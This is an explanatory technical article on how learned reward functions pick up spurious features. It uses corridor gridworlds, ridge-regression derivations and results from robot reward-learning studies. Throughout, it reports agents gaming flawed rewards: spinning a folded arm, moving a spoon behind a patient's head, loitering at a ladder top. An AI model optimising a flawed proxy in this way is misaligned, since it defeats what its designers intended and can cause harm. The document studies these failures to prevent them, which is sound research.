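# Spurious correlations in learned reward functions and unsafe behaviour in gridworlds

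## Rewards, features and hazards in a gridworld

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each situation the agent may reach. Programmers write this function themselves in textbook problems, but nobody knows how to write it for many practical tasks, so engineers fit one to data from people, such as recordings of the task done well or judgements about which of two attempts was better.

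A reward function fitted to data may reward an incidental property that accompanied success throughout the data. An agent that optimises this function may behave well from its usual starting positions, where the property and success still go together, but walk into danger from elsewhere. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in small simulated robots and in gridworlds, which are maps made of square cells.

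### States, moves and return

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe the usual form: a two-dimensional board, something like a chessboard, on which the agent occupies one cell and at each step moves left, right, up or down. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A single corridor of eleven cells is enough to show most of what follows, with lava (L) at one end and a goal (G) at the other:

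```
cell   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
       L   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   G
```

The agent gets +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, the default values in the environments of Leike and colleagues. We set the reward for entering the lava to −50. Each run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the lava or has taken a hundred steps.

The mathematical name for such a set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the eleven positions), a set of actions (the moves), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a start-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The return of an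 episode is the sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is its average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, an agent that starts in cell 7 and walks right has a return of 50 − 3 = 47.

The average depends on where episodes begin. If they begin in cells 6 to 9 with equal probability, a policy that always moves right has a value of 47.5. A policy that moves right in cells 5 to 9 and left in cells 1 to 4 has the same value, because the agent never visits the cells where the two policies differ. If an episode began in cell 3, only the second policy would take the agent into the lava.

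### Learning a reward from people

The true reward is the one that expresses what the designer or user wants. It is easy to write down for the corridor because someone can list everything in it that matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of sensor readings but it is not clear which function. People can often recognise a good result that they could neither describe in code nor perform themselves. Writing a reward by hand also means choosing the sizes of the bonuses and penalties, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes avoiding those arbitrary choices as the main benefit of fitting the reward to human input. The fitted reward is still an approximation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward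 Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists both hand-crafting and learning from preferences as sources of imperfect rewards, the latter because human feedback may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to learn a reward from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would make that performance optimal. The method assumes that the demonstrator is approximately optimal, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes, but real people often are not. Even perfect demonstrations don't determine the reward, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the common way to choose among them, which is to favour rewards whose optimal policies are as random as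 possible. Suppose every demonstration in the corridor starts in cells 6 to 9 and goes right. A reward of +50 at the goal and −50 in the lava explains them all. So does a reward of +50 at both the goal and the lava, since even from cell 6 the goal is four steps away and the lava six. An agent that optimises the second reward from cell 3 walks into the lava because it is closer than the goal.

Comparisons ask less of the person. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, several hundred to several thousand times per task. To turn choices into a reward, the method treats each choice as a noisy sign of which clip has the higher total reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

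$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ². The learned reward is $\hat r$, and the sums run over the states and actions in each clip. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 for σ¹ gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward means adjusting $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, so that the model gives high probability to the choices people made. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. It applies to a whole clip, so no single label identifies which step, or which property of that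 step, made the clip better.

People can also label behaviour directly. They may score each timestep, and ordinary regression then fits a function to the scores. Or they may record only whether an attempt succeeded. According to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), the usual way to use success labels is to train a classifier to distinguish goal images in successful attempts from other images in failed ones, then use the classifier's output as the reward. Any feature that separates the two sets of images can then raise the reward, even if it has nothing to do with success.

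### Features, coverage and unsafe behaviour

A feature is any property of a state that a reward function can take as input, such as the cell number, the distance to the goal or the colour of the floor. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a case where the true reward depends on feature z₁ and not on feature z₂, but the two are highly correlated in the training data. A learner that minimises its average error may then build z₂ into the reward. Here z₂ is a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the true reward in the data without determining it. In one group of the paper's gridworld tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. The water is therefore still at the end of runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and halts, but it would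 also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else.

Whether a learner can discover this depends on coverage, meaning which states and feature combinations the data contain and how often. Runs that stop halfway would include still water when the goal has not been reached. In the corridor, demonstrations that start in cells 6 to 9 and go right do not cover cells 0 to 5.

To judge the resulting policy, experimenters often use regret, the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy in question:

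$$\text{regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

Both values come from the true reward, and π* is the policy that maximises it. Regret measures loss well but danger poorly. From cell 7 the best return is 47. An agent that walks left into the lava has a return of −57 and a regret of 104. An agent that pushes against the side wall for all hundred steps has a return of −100 and a regret of 147, so by this measure pushing against the wall is worse than walking into the lava. A large enough lava penalty would reverse the order, but regret would still mix wasted time with harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a comparison with the optimum cannot separate a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one. They propose measuring harm against the value that would have resulted with no agent at all.

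In a gridworld, a hazard is a cell or region with a large penalty under the true reward, and behaviour is unsafe when the agent enters one. An experimenter can count these entries and report the count alongside the regret.

### Three failures that look alike

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) defines reward misidentification as a learned reward that predicts held-out preference data well but produces poor true reward once an agent optimises it. (Some papers call this "reward confusion" or "causal confusion".) In one task, a simulated robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. The learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The two agree in front of the face, where most of the training runs make their approach. Past the mouth, the distance grows again while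 the signed difference keeps moving in the rewarded direction, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon travels behind the patient's head.

Goal misgeneralisation can produce similar behaviour even when the reward is correct throughout training, because the policy may still learn a different goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which collecting a coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. It is hard to tell how thoroughly they ignored it, because any agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023),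 the trained agent took the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only cycled through rightward moves took it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) found the same thing in a gridworld. Agents earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters hit them, and could pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples.

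The effect of further training distinguishes this failure fairly cleanly from misidentification. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar result for a task with cheese in a corner, where methods that seek out high-regret levels kept the agent on the true goal when only 1% of levels distinguished that goal from its proxy. This works because the reward is for the right goal, and the agent only needs levels that distinguish that goal from the proxy. More training would not help the feeding robot, because its reward is highest in the wrong place and a better optimiser would only get the spoon there more reliably.

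Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) applies it wherever optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor true reward, whether a person wrote the imperfect reward or an algorithm learned it. In the paper's example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would value the second plan twice as highly. The feeding robot also fits the definition, so a single case can involve both misidentification (how the reward came to be wrong) and hacking (what the agent did with it).

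Skalse and colleagues call two rewards "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, when all randomised policies are allowed, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or the two order all policies identically. Being unhackable is therefore a very strict standard, as they acknowledge, and almost any learned reward will fail it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, the performance of an existing base policy. In its traffic example, an optimised policy counts as hacking when it earns less true reward than typical human driving.

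### Why researchers use gridworlds

Leike and colleagues use gridworlds because the learning problem is very simple and few confounding factors can disturb an experiment. Gridworlds also suit the study of learned rewards because the experimenter can write the true reward into the simulator, hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to score the behaviour. The boards in Leike and colleagues' suite are at most 10 by 10 cells, small enough to start the agent in every open cell and see which starts end in lava. For the corridor, this takes nine runs. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since adapted the suite for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

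Leike and colleagues regard gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that fails in one is unlikely to behave safely anywhere harder. They caution that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists, and that gridworlds leave out every difficulty that comes from complexity. A gridworld has few features, and the experimenter knows them all, whereas a camera image contains many properties that might happen to correlate with success. Gridworld experiments can also leave out human error. Even in their robot simulations, Tien and colleagues computed the preference labels from the true reward instead of asking people, while Christiano and colleagues, who did ask people, allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Outside a simulator, people may also disagree about what the hazard is, but in a gridworld somebody has already decided which cells are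 lava and what penalty they carry. Chen and colleagues set the penalty at −1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal.

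## How a correlated feature acquires weight in the learned reward

The simplest learned reward is a weighted sum of features. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the weights, then

$$\hat r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

Practical systems mostly use neural networks, but the weighted sum has exact solutions and is enough to show how an irrelevant feature gains weight.

### What comparisons leave open

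The total reward of a clip is w·Φ(σ), where Φ(σ) is the sum of the clip's features over all its steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot d)}, \qquad d = \Phi(\sigma^1) - \Phi(\sigma^2)$$

Each comparison constrains w only along its own difference vector d. If a vector v is perpendicular to every difference vector in the data (v·d = 0), then w and w + cv give the same probability for every choice, for any number c. More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate them.

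*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the large one. If each box has a size feature (1 if large) and a colour feature (1 if red), every difference vector is (1, 1), so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the difference vector is (1, −1). The choice then depends on the size weight minus the colour weight, which the comparisons do not constrain.

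The data don't determine the free component of the weights, so something else must, usually a regulariser, which is a penalty on large weights that the engineer adds to the fitting error. In Bayesian methods, a prior serves the same purpose. A penalty on squared weights sets the free component to zero, because this makes the weights smaller without making the fit worse. Gradient descent on a linear model has the same effect without a penalty if it starts from zero, since every update is a multiple of some d and so never moves the weights along v. In the box example, both methods give size and colour equal weight, so the large blue box and the small red one get the same reward.

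Hwang and colleagues ran a simulated version with neural networks and two cubes of different size and colour. The preferred clip always showed the robot handling the larger cube, whose colour was fixed within each task. They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on 1,000 comparisons per task, then swapped the colours. The table shows the share of comparisons the model ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

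| Task | Numerical input, same colours | Numerical input, swapped | Camera images, same colours | Camera images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The pick model with numerical input is close to the tie that the linear calculation predicts, while the pull model with images relied almost entirely on colour and the push model with numerical input hardly used it. This spread is expected when the data don't determine how much weight colour gets and the result depends on details of the task and the input format. In a related experiment on two tasks, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved an ordinary model only marginally.

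### The corridor with a glowing goal

The same thing can happen with a hazard in place of a coloured cube. Turn the corridor round, so that the goal is at cell 0 and the lava at cell 10, and add a feature called glow, which is 1 for both of them and 0 for the floor:

```
cell   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
       G   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   L
glow   1   0   0   0   0   0   0   0   0   0   1
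```

As before, reaching the goal or the lava ends the episode, and each move carries a penalty of 1, which the engineer knows and subtracts separately. The engineer has to learn only the reward for arriving in a cell, which is truly +10 for the goal, −10 for the lava and 0 for the floor. The learned reward has three features (goal, lava and glow), so the correct weights are 10, −10 and 0.

Now suppose people label the floor and the goal but nobody labels the lava. All three features are zero on the floor, so any weights fit the floor labels. The goal label requires only that the goal and glow weights sum to 10. The lava weight affects none of the labels. All of these weights therefore fit the data exactly:

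| Goal weight | Lava weight | Glow weight | Sum of squares | Learned reward for lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 200 | −10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 | +5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | +10 |

Ridge regression is the standard way to choose among such fits. It minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, and its solution, in the notation of Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, is

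$$\hat w = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top g$$

Here X has one row of features for each of the n labelled states, g lists the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two features that always occur together have identical columns in X. Without a penalty the matrix $X^\top X$ then has no inverse and the problem has no unique solution. With a penalty, each of the two features gets the weight

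$$\frac{\sum_i x_i g_i}{2\sum_i x_i^2 + n\lambda}$$

where $x_i$ is their shared value in row i. As λ shrinks towards zero, this approaches exactly half of what either feature would get on its own. In the corridor the weights approach 5 for the goal, 5 for glow and 0 for lava, which is the fit with the smallest sum of squares. Lava, which nobody labelled, gets a learned reward of +5, and the correct weights have the largest sum of squares in the table.

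A different penalty would not help much. Engineers often penalise the absolute size of the weights when they want few active features, but that penalty is the same for the last three rows, so the lava could get anything from 0 to +10. The equal split also depends on units. If the glow feature recorded a brightness of 3 instead of 1, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights would have a goal weight of 1 and a glow weight of 3. Glow would then supply 9 of the goal's 10 points, and the lava would get +9.

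### When the correlation is imperfect

One lava label changes the corridor completely if the penalty is tiny. The glow weight now has to satisfy two conflicting demands, +10 at the goal and −10 at the lava, and the smallest fit is the correct one. A stronger penalty makes the correction slower. With 100 goal labels and nλ fixed at 10, the ridge formula gives:

| Lava labels | Goal weight | Glow weight | Lava weight | Learned reward for lava |
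|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 2.8 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 1.7 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0 | −9.1 | −9.1 |

The learned reward for lava is still positive after the first three lava labels, even though all three are correct. Because there are also 100 goal labels, a few large errors at the lava add less to the total loss than the larger weights needed to correct them would.

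The strength of the correlation matters as well. Take a true feature and a spurious one, both with variance 1 and with correlation ρ, and let the true reward equal the true feature. With plenty of data, ridge regression gives the spurious feature the weight

$$w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}$$

With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the weight on the correlated feature is about 0.05, 0.23 and 0.43 when the correlation ρ is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, respectively. With no penalty, the weight is zero for any correlation below 1. A very large penalty also shrinks it toward zero, along with every other weight.

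Bombari and Mondelli prove a similar pattern for regression with many features. To measure reliance on the spurious part of an input, they keep that part, replace the rest with something unrelated, and check how much the model's output still varies with the original label. For example, they replace a boat with a truck but keep the blue background. With no penalty and enough data for a unique solution, reliance averages zero over the noise in the labels. As the penalty increases, reliance rises and eventually falls. Given enough data and suitably standardised features, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning the penalty for accuracy on data from the same source therefore leaves some weight on the background, which is the right choice as long as boats keep appearing on blue backgrounds.

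Bombari and Mondelli's bounds also depend on how simple the spurious part is. It is simple when a few patterns account for most of its variation, as with a plain background, where the pixels change together. When the researchers processed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to spread the variation more evenly, the model relied on them less.

Robot experiments give similar results. In one test by Hwang and colleagues, the better clips had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. After they swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model ranked only 23.3% of comparisons correctly. The background was a much easier cue than the quality of the robot's movement. Tien and colleagues found a related problem in a task where a robot scratches an itch. A scratch requires contact, movement of the contact point and limited force, and a reward model given all three still failed to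 combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers supplied a ready-made "scratched" feature. They suspect that the model had learned simpler correlations involving only a few variables.

A spurious feature gains a further advantage if the relevant feature is noisier. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, construct a case where a model must predict a reward that the agent can earn in two places. One is easy to reach and the other lies at the end of a chain of correct moves. The relevant feature switches on in both places but fails with probability p. The spurious feature always switches on in the easy place and never in the hard one. When the agent moves at random, each extra link in the chain roughly halves the share of visits to the hard place. Once that share falls below p, the spurious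 feature gives the lower average error. For p = 1%, a chain of about seven moves is enough. If p is zero, a single visit to the hard place makes the relevant feature the better choice, just as a single lava label did in the corridor with a tiny penalty.

Errors in the labels have a similar effect, because a few counterexamples can look like mistakes. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose probabilistically instead of always picking the better clip. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet the resulting policies did much worse than those from error-free labels. Adding data with the same share of errors seemed to make performance worse, and label errors were especially damaging when the inputs included irrelevant features.

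It is tempting to think that a bigger network without a penalty would avoid all this. Bombari and Mondelli analyse a network with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than training examples. They show that it makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{D}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

where D is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p now the number of parameters, and μ₁ and μ̃ the sizes of the linear and non-linear parts of the network's activation function. The penalty $\tilde\lambda$ is positive even when λ is zero, so the network relies on the spurious feature anyway. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples it is about 0.05 for the common tanh activation. For a nearly linear activation it is about 0.005, and reliance is close to zero. They trained ordinary two-layer networks on coloured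 digits and on the boat and truck photographs, and these also kept a significant reliance with almost no explicit penalty.

The evidence on learned rewards is more mixed. Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward network steadily improved the policy only in the feeding task, and only with their largest dataset of 52,326 comparisons. They also measured two networks' distance from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was closer on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states an agent visited while optimising the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). Extra capacity can evidently bring a learned reward closer to the true one on the training data without improving it elsewhere.

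### Where the correlations come from

Sometimes two features are correlated because they share a cause. Volodin and colleagues give the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. The crowing predicts the sunrise well but doesn't cause it, and the sun still rises for someone who moves out of earshot. A gridworld designer can build in the same relation by making every special cell glow.

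Data collection can also create a correlation that does not exist in the world. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, a cube's size was linked to its colour only by the choice of scenes. The feeding robot's signed-difference error also came from how the training runs were collected. Tien and colleagues also trained a two-jointed arm to reach for a target. Their data happened to contain slightly more states that combined high reward with fast joint movement, and the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight, which led the arm to fold up and spin.

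Pooling data from several people can have the same effect. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, consider experts who all perform a task well but have different preferences about how. Suppose most recordings of a delivery route come from one courier who likes to walk past a bakery. If an algorithm pools every courier's recordings under the label "expert", passing the bakery will look like part of doing the job well. To avoid this, they keep the sources separate and look for a reward that holds across all of them.

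Redundant sensors are another common source. Two thermometers in the same room agree almost perfectly, and splitting the weight between them is sensible because their errors partly cancel. It becomes a problem when the redundant sensors measure an irrelevant property. Suppose nine sensors all record the corridor's glow. The smallest fit gives each sensor and the goal feature a weight of 1, so the lava gets +9, the same as if the brightness had been tripled. A camera is an extreme case because one coloured object fills many pixels, which may partly explain why colour dominated when Hwang and colleagues switched to images.

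A learned reward can also give weight to irrelevant features when a relevant one is missing from its inputs. Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the inputs to the feeding reward. The learned reward then put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. The robot still brought the spoon near the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4.0% instead of 97.3%. A robot that trained on the true reward without seeing the food succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task was feasible with the reduced inputs and the failure came from the learned reward.

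### Steps that are only means to the goal

An intermediate step toward a goal also correlates with success, and this link is genuine because the step brings the agent closer to the reward. The mistake is to reward the step for its own sake. In the corridor, cell 1 is plain floor with a true reward of 0, but it has a value of 9 because an agent there is one move from +10. Cell 2 has a value of 8. If a learned reward mixed in a fifth of these values, it would give the agent 1.8 for arriving in cell 1 and 1.6 for arriving in cell 2. Both amounts exceed the penalty for a move, so an agent with a hundred steps would collect more reward by moving back and forth between the two cells than by finishing.

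Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mixture conflation. A learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting,

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where r is the true reward, c is positive and β lies above 0 and at most 1. $V_*(s)$ is the value of state s, meaning the reward to expect from there onwards under the best policy, relative to that policy's long-run average.

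The environment has three states and never ends. The "common" state gives a reward of 0, the "instrumental" state gives −1 and the "terminal" state gives a large reward M. In the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the instrumental state with only a small probability ε. Moving from the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the instrumental state. The best policy always moves, for an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, for an average of −1.

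The main theorem of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, makes the worst policy optimal under the learned reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. The extended version gives explicit thresholds: ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For example, with β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, always moving earns a true average of about 9.8 per step. If we leave the common state's learned reward at 0, the instrumental state's learned reward is about 97 and the terminal state's about 999. Staying in the instrumental state then earns about 97 per step under the learned reward, while always moving earns only about 10.7, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. With these values of M and ε, a β of just over 1% would be enough for staying to earn more than moving under the learned reward.

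Ordinary comparisons can produce this conflation. Suppose a rater judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. This is reasonable, since most people would prefer a clip that ends one step from the goal to one that ends far away. The fitting method of Christiano and colleagues, however, assumes that raters count only the rewards within the clip. When two one-step clips start from the same state, that state's reward cancels, so the rater's choice depends on the difference in value between the two end states, which the method fits as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if such comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this learned reward makes the worst policy optimal once M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely above 1 when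 ε is small. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

A few correct labels were enough to fix the glowing lava problem, but more comparisons of this sort would not help here. The problem remains even with unlimited data and raters who make no errors, because the assumption about how people choose is wrong.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this error when the agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit some state with high value and below-average reward. They point to earlier experiments with learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact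 definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, so the game illustrates the mechanism but does not test the theorem.

Engineers often reward progress deliberately to speed up learning, and there are established ways to do this without changing which policies are best. Marklund and colleagues also cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who studied raters whose choices reflect the optimal advantage, which is how an action compares with the best action available in the same state. The best action has an advantage of zero, so an agent gains nothing by loitering. A learned reward that exactly equals the advantage therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks with episodes that end.

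## Why high test accuracy does not show that a reward is right

Engineers usually check a learned reward by holding back some of the labelled comparisons and counting how many the reward ranks correctly. A reward with any of the faults described so far can do well on this check. Tien and colleagues made what they call the first systematic study of this problem, and their experiments also show how to tell a wrong reward from an agent that failed to learn.

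### Accurate rewards, failed agents

The main experiment used three simulated tasks described earlier: an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), the feeding robot and the itch-scratching robot. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it at six levels of randomness, from no random actions to only random actions. They compared each of 324 runs with every other run and used the true reward to label all 52,326 comparisons without error. They then fitted a reward network to these labels and trained new agents on its output for a million steps. The results are averages over three random seeds.

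| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the learned reward on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, agent trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Success rate, agent trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| True return, agent trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| True return, agent trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
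| Learned return, agent trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Learned return, agent trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |

(The feeding success rate of 97.3% mentioned in the previous section comes from a separate experiment, probably with a larger reward network.)

Accuracy was almost the same on the training and test comparisons, so overfitting doesn't explain the failures. Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain them either, because the failing agent has a higher learned return than the successful one in all three tasks. If the successful agent had the higher learned return, more training might close the gap. But an agent that began with the successful behaviour could raise its learned return by abandoning it.

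In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, by contrast, the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons ranked the two agents correctly. The agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 86% of runs and had a return of 816 under the learned reward, compared with 33% and 191 for the agent trained on the learned reward. Better optimisation would therefore probably have helped. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the task. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. With only 780 comparisons, however, even this task produced a learned reward that ranked the agent trained on it above the better agent trained on the true reward.

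More data raised accuracy but did not reliably improve behaviour. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, the success rate on the feeding task rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. But in Reacher, the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

### What the test comparisons contained

The test set consisted of all 1,770 pairs of 60 new runs from the same noisy expert. If each of the six noise levels supplied ten runs, 1,500 of the pairs would have different noise levels. A reward based only on how erratic a run looked would rank those pairs correctly, provided that less noise always meant a higher true return. With random guesses on the other 270 pairs, it would score about 92%. This figure is rough because noisier runs must sometimes do better by luck, but an accuracy above 90% may require little more than telling competent behaviour from random behaviour.

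The test runs also leave out whatever the training runs leave out. In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's front-to-back position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward varies with this position like −|d|, and the learned reward like d. Both equal −10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is ten centimetres behind, the true value is −10 and the learned value is +10. In most runs the spoon approaches from the front, so a test set made in the same way has few comparisons that could expose the error.

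In Reacher, the learned reward correctly ranked runs where the arm only folded up below runs where it reached the target. The reward also put a small weight on joint speed, which mattered little at the speeds in the data. But the new agent spun its folded arm so fast that the speed term gave it a higher return than reaching the target would have. The itch-scratching reward overvalued movement in two joints, and the agent moved the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

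A test set can reveal such errors if it breaks the correlation, as when Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of their cubes, but they knew that colour was the feature to change.

### Irrelevant inputs, label errors and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. The Reacher network's inputs included joint angles and joint speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Removing all the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the resulting policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. It did not help in the feeding task, where the learned reward's main error is in how it uses a relevant feature.

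They also used KL divergence to estimate how far each agent moved from the training data as it optimised the learned reward. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With the irrelevant inputs removed, it fell from 18.7 to 8.6 in itch scratching but rose from 4.7 to 7.0 in feeding.

The label experiments compared the probabilistic raters described earlier with raters that gave less weight to the earlier part of a run, raters that made mistakes 10% of the time, and raters that skipped any pair in which both runs scored below a threshold. Reward models trained on labels from the probabilistic and skipping raters matched or exceeded the test accuracy of models trained on complete, error-free labels, but they led to far worse policies. The skipping raters' labels are all correct, but they include no comparisons between two bad runs, so the network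 presumably has less information for distinguishing a minor failure from a serious one. Across the label experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others that had less data and 98.5% accuracy.

Missing information caused the largest shift in the feeding task. When the reward network's input did not include the food, the divergence between the training data and the agent's behaviour rose from 4.7 to 45.7.

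### How an average hides a ruinous error

Accuracy is an average over the test data, whereas an optimiser searches for the highest reward among everything the agent can do. An error too rare to affect the average can therefore determine which behaviour the optimiser selects. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a simple case with one good output and many bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the learned reward gives the bad ones a positive value, such as +1.

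Suppose the starting policy produces a bad output once in a thousand tries. On samples from this policy, the learned reward has a mean squared error of only 0.004, and about one random pair in 500 contains both a good and a bad output. The policy is then trained to maximise the learned reward, with a penalty for departing from its starting point. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the probability of each output by $\exp(\beta \hat r)$ and rescales, where β sets the strength of optimisation. With β = 10, the odds of a bad output grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the trained policy produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

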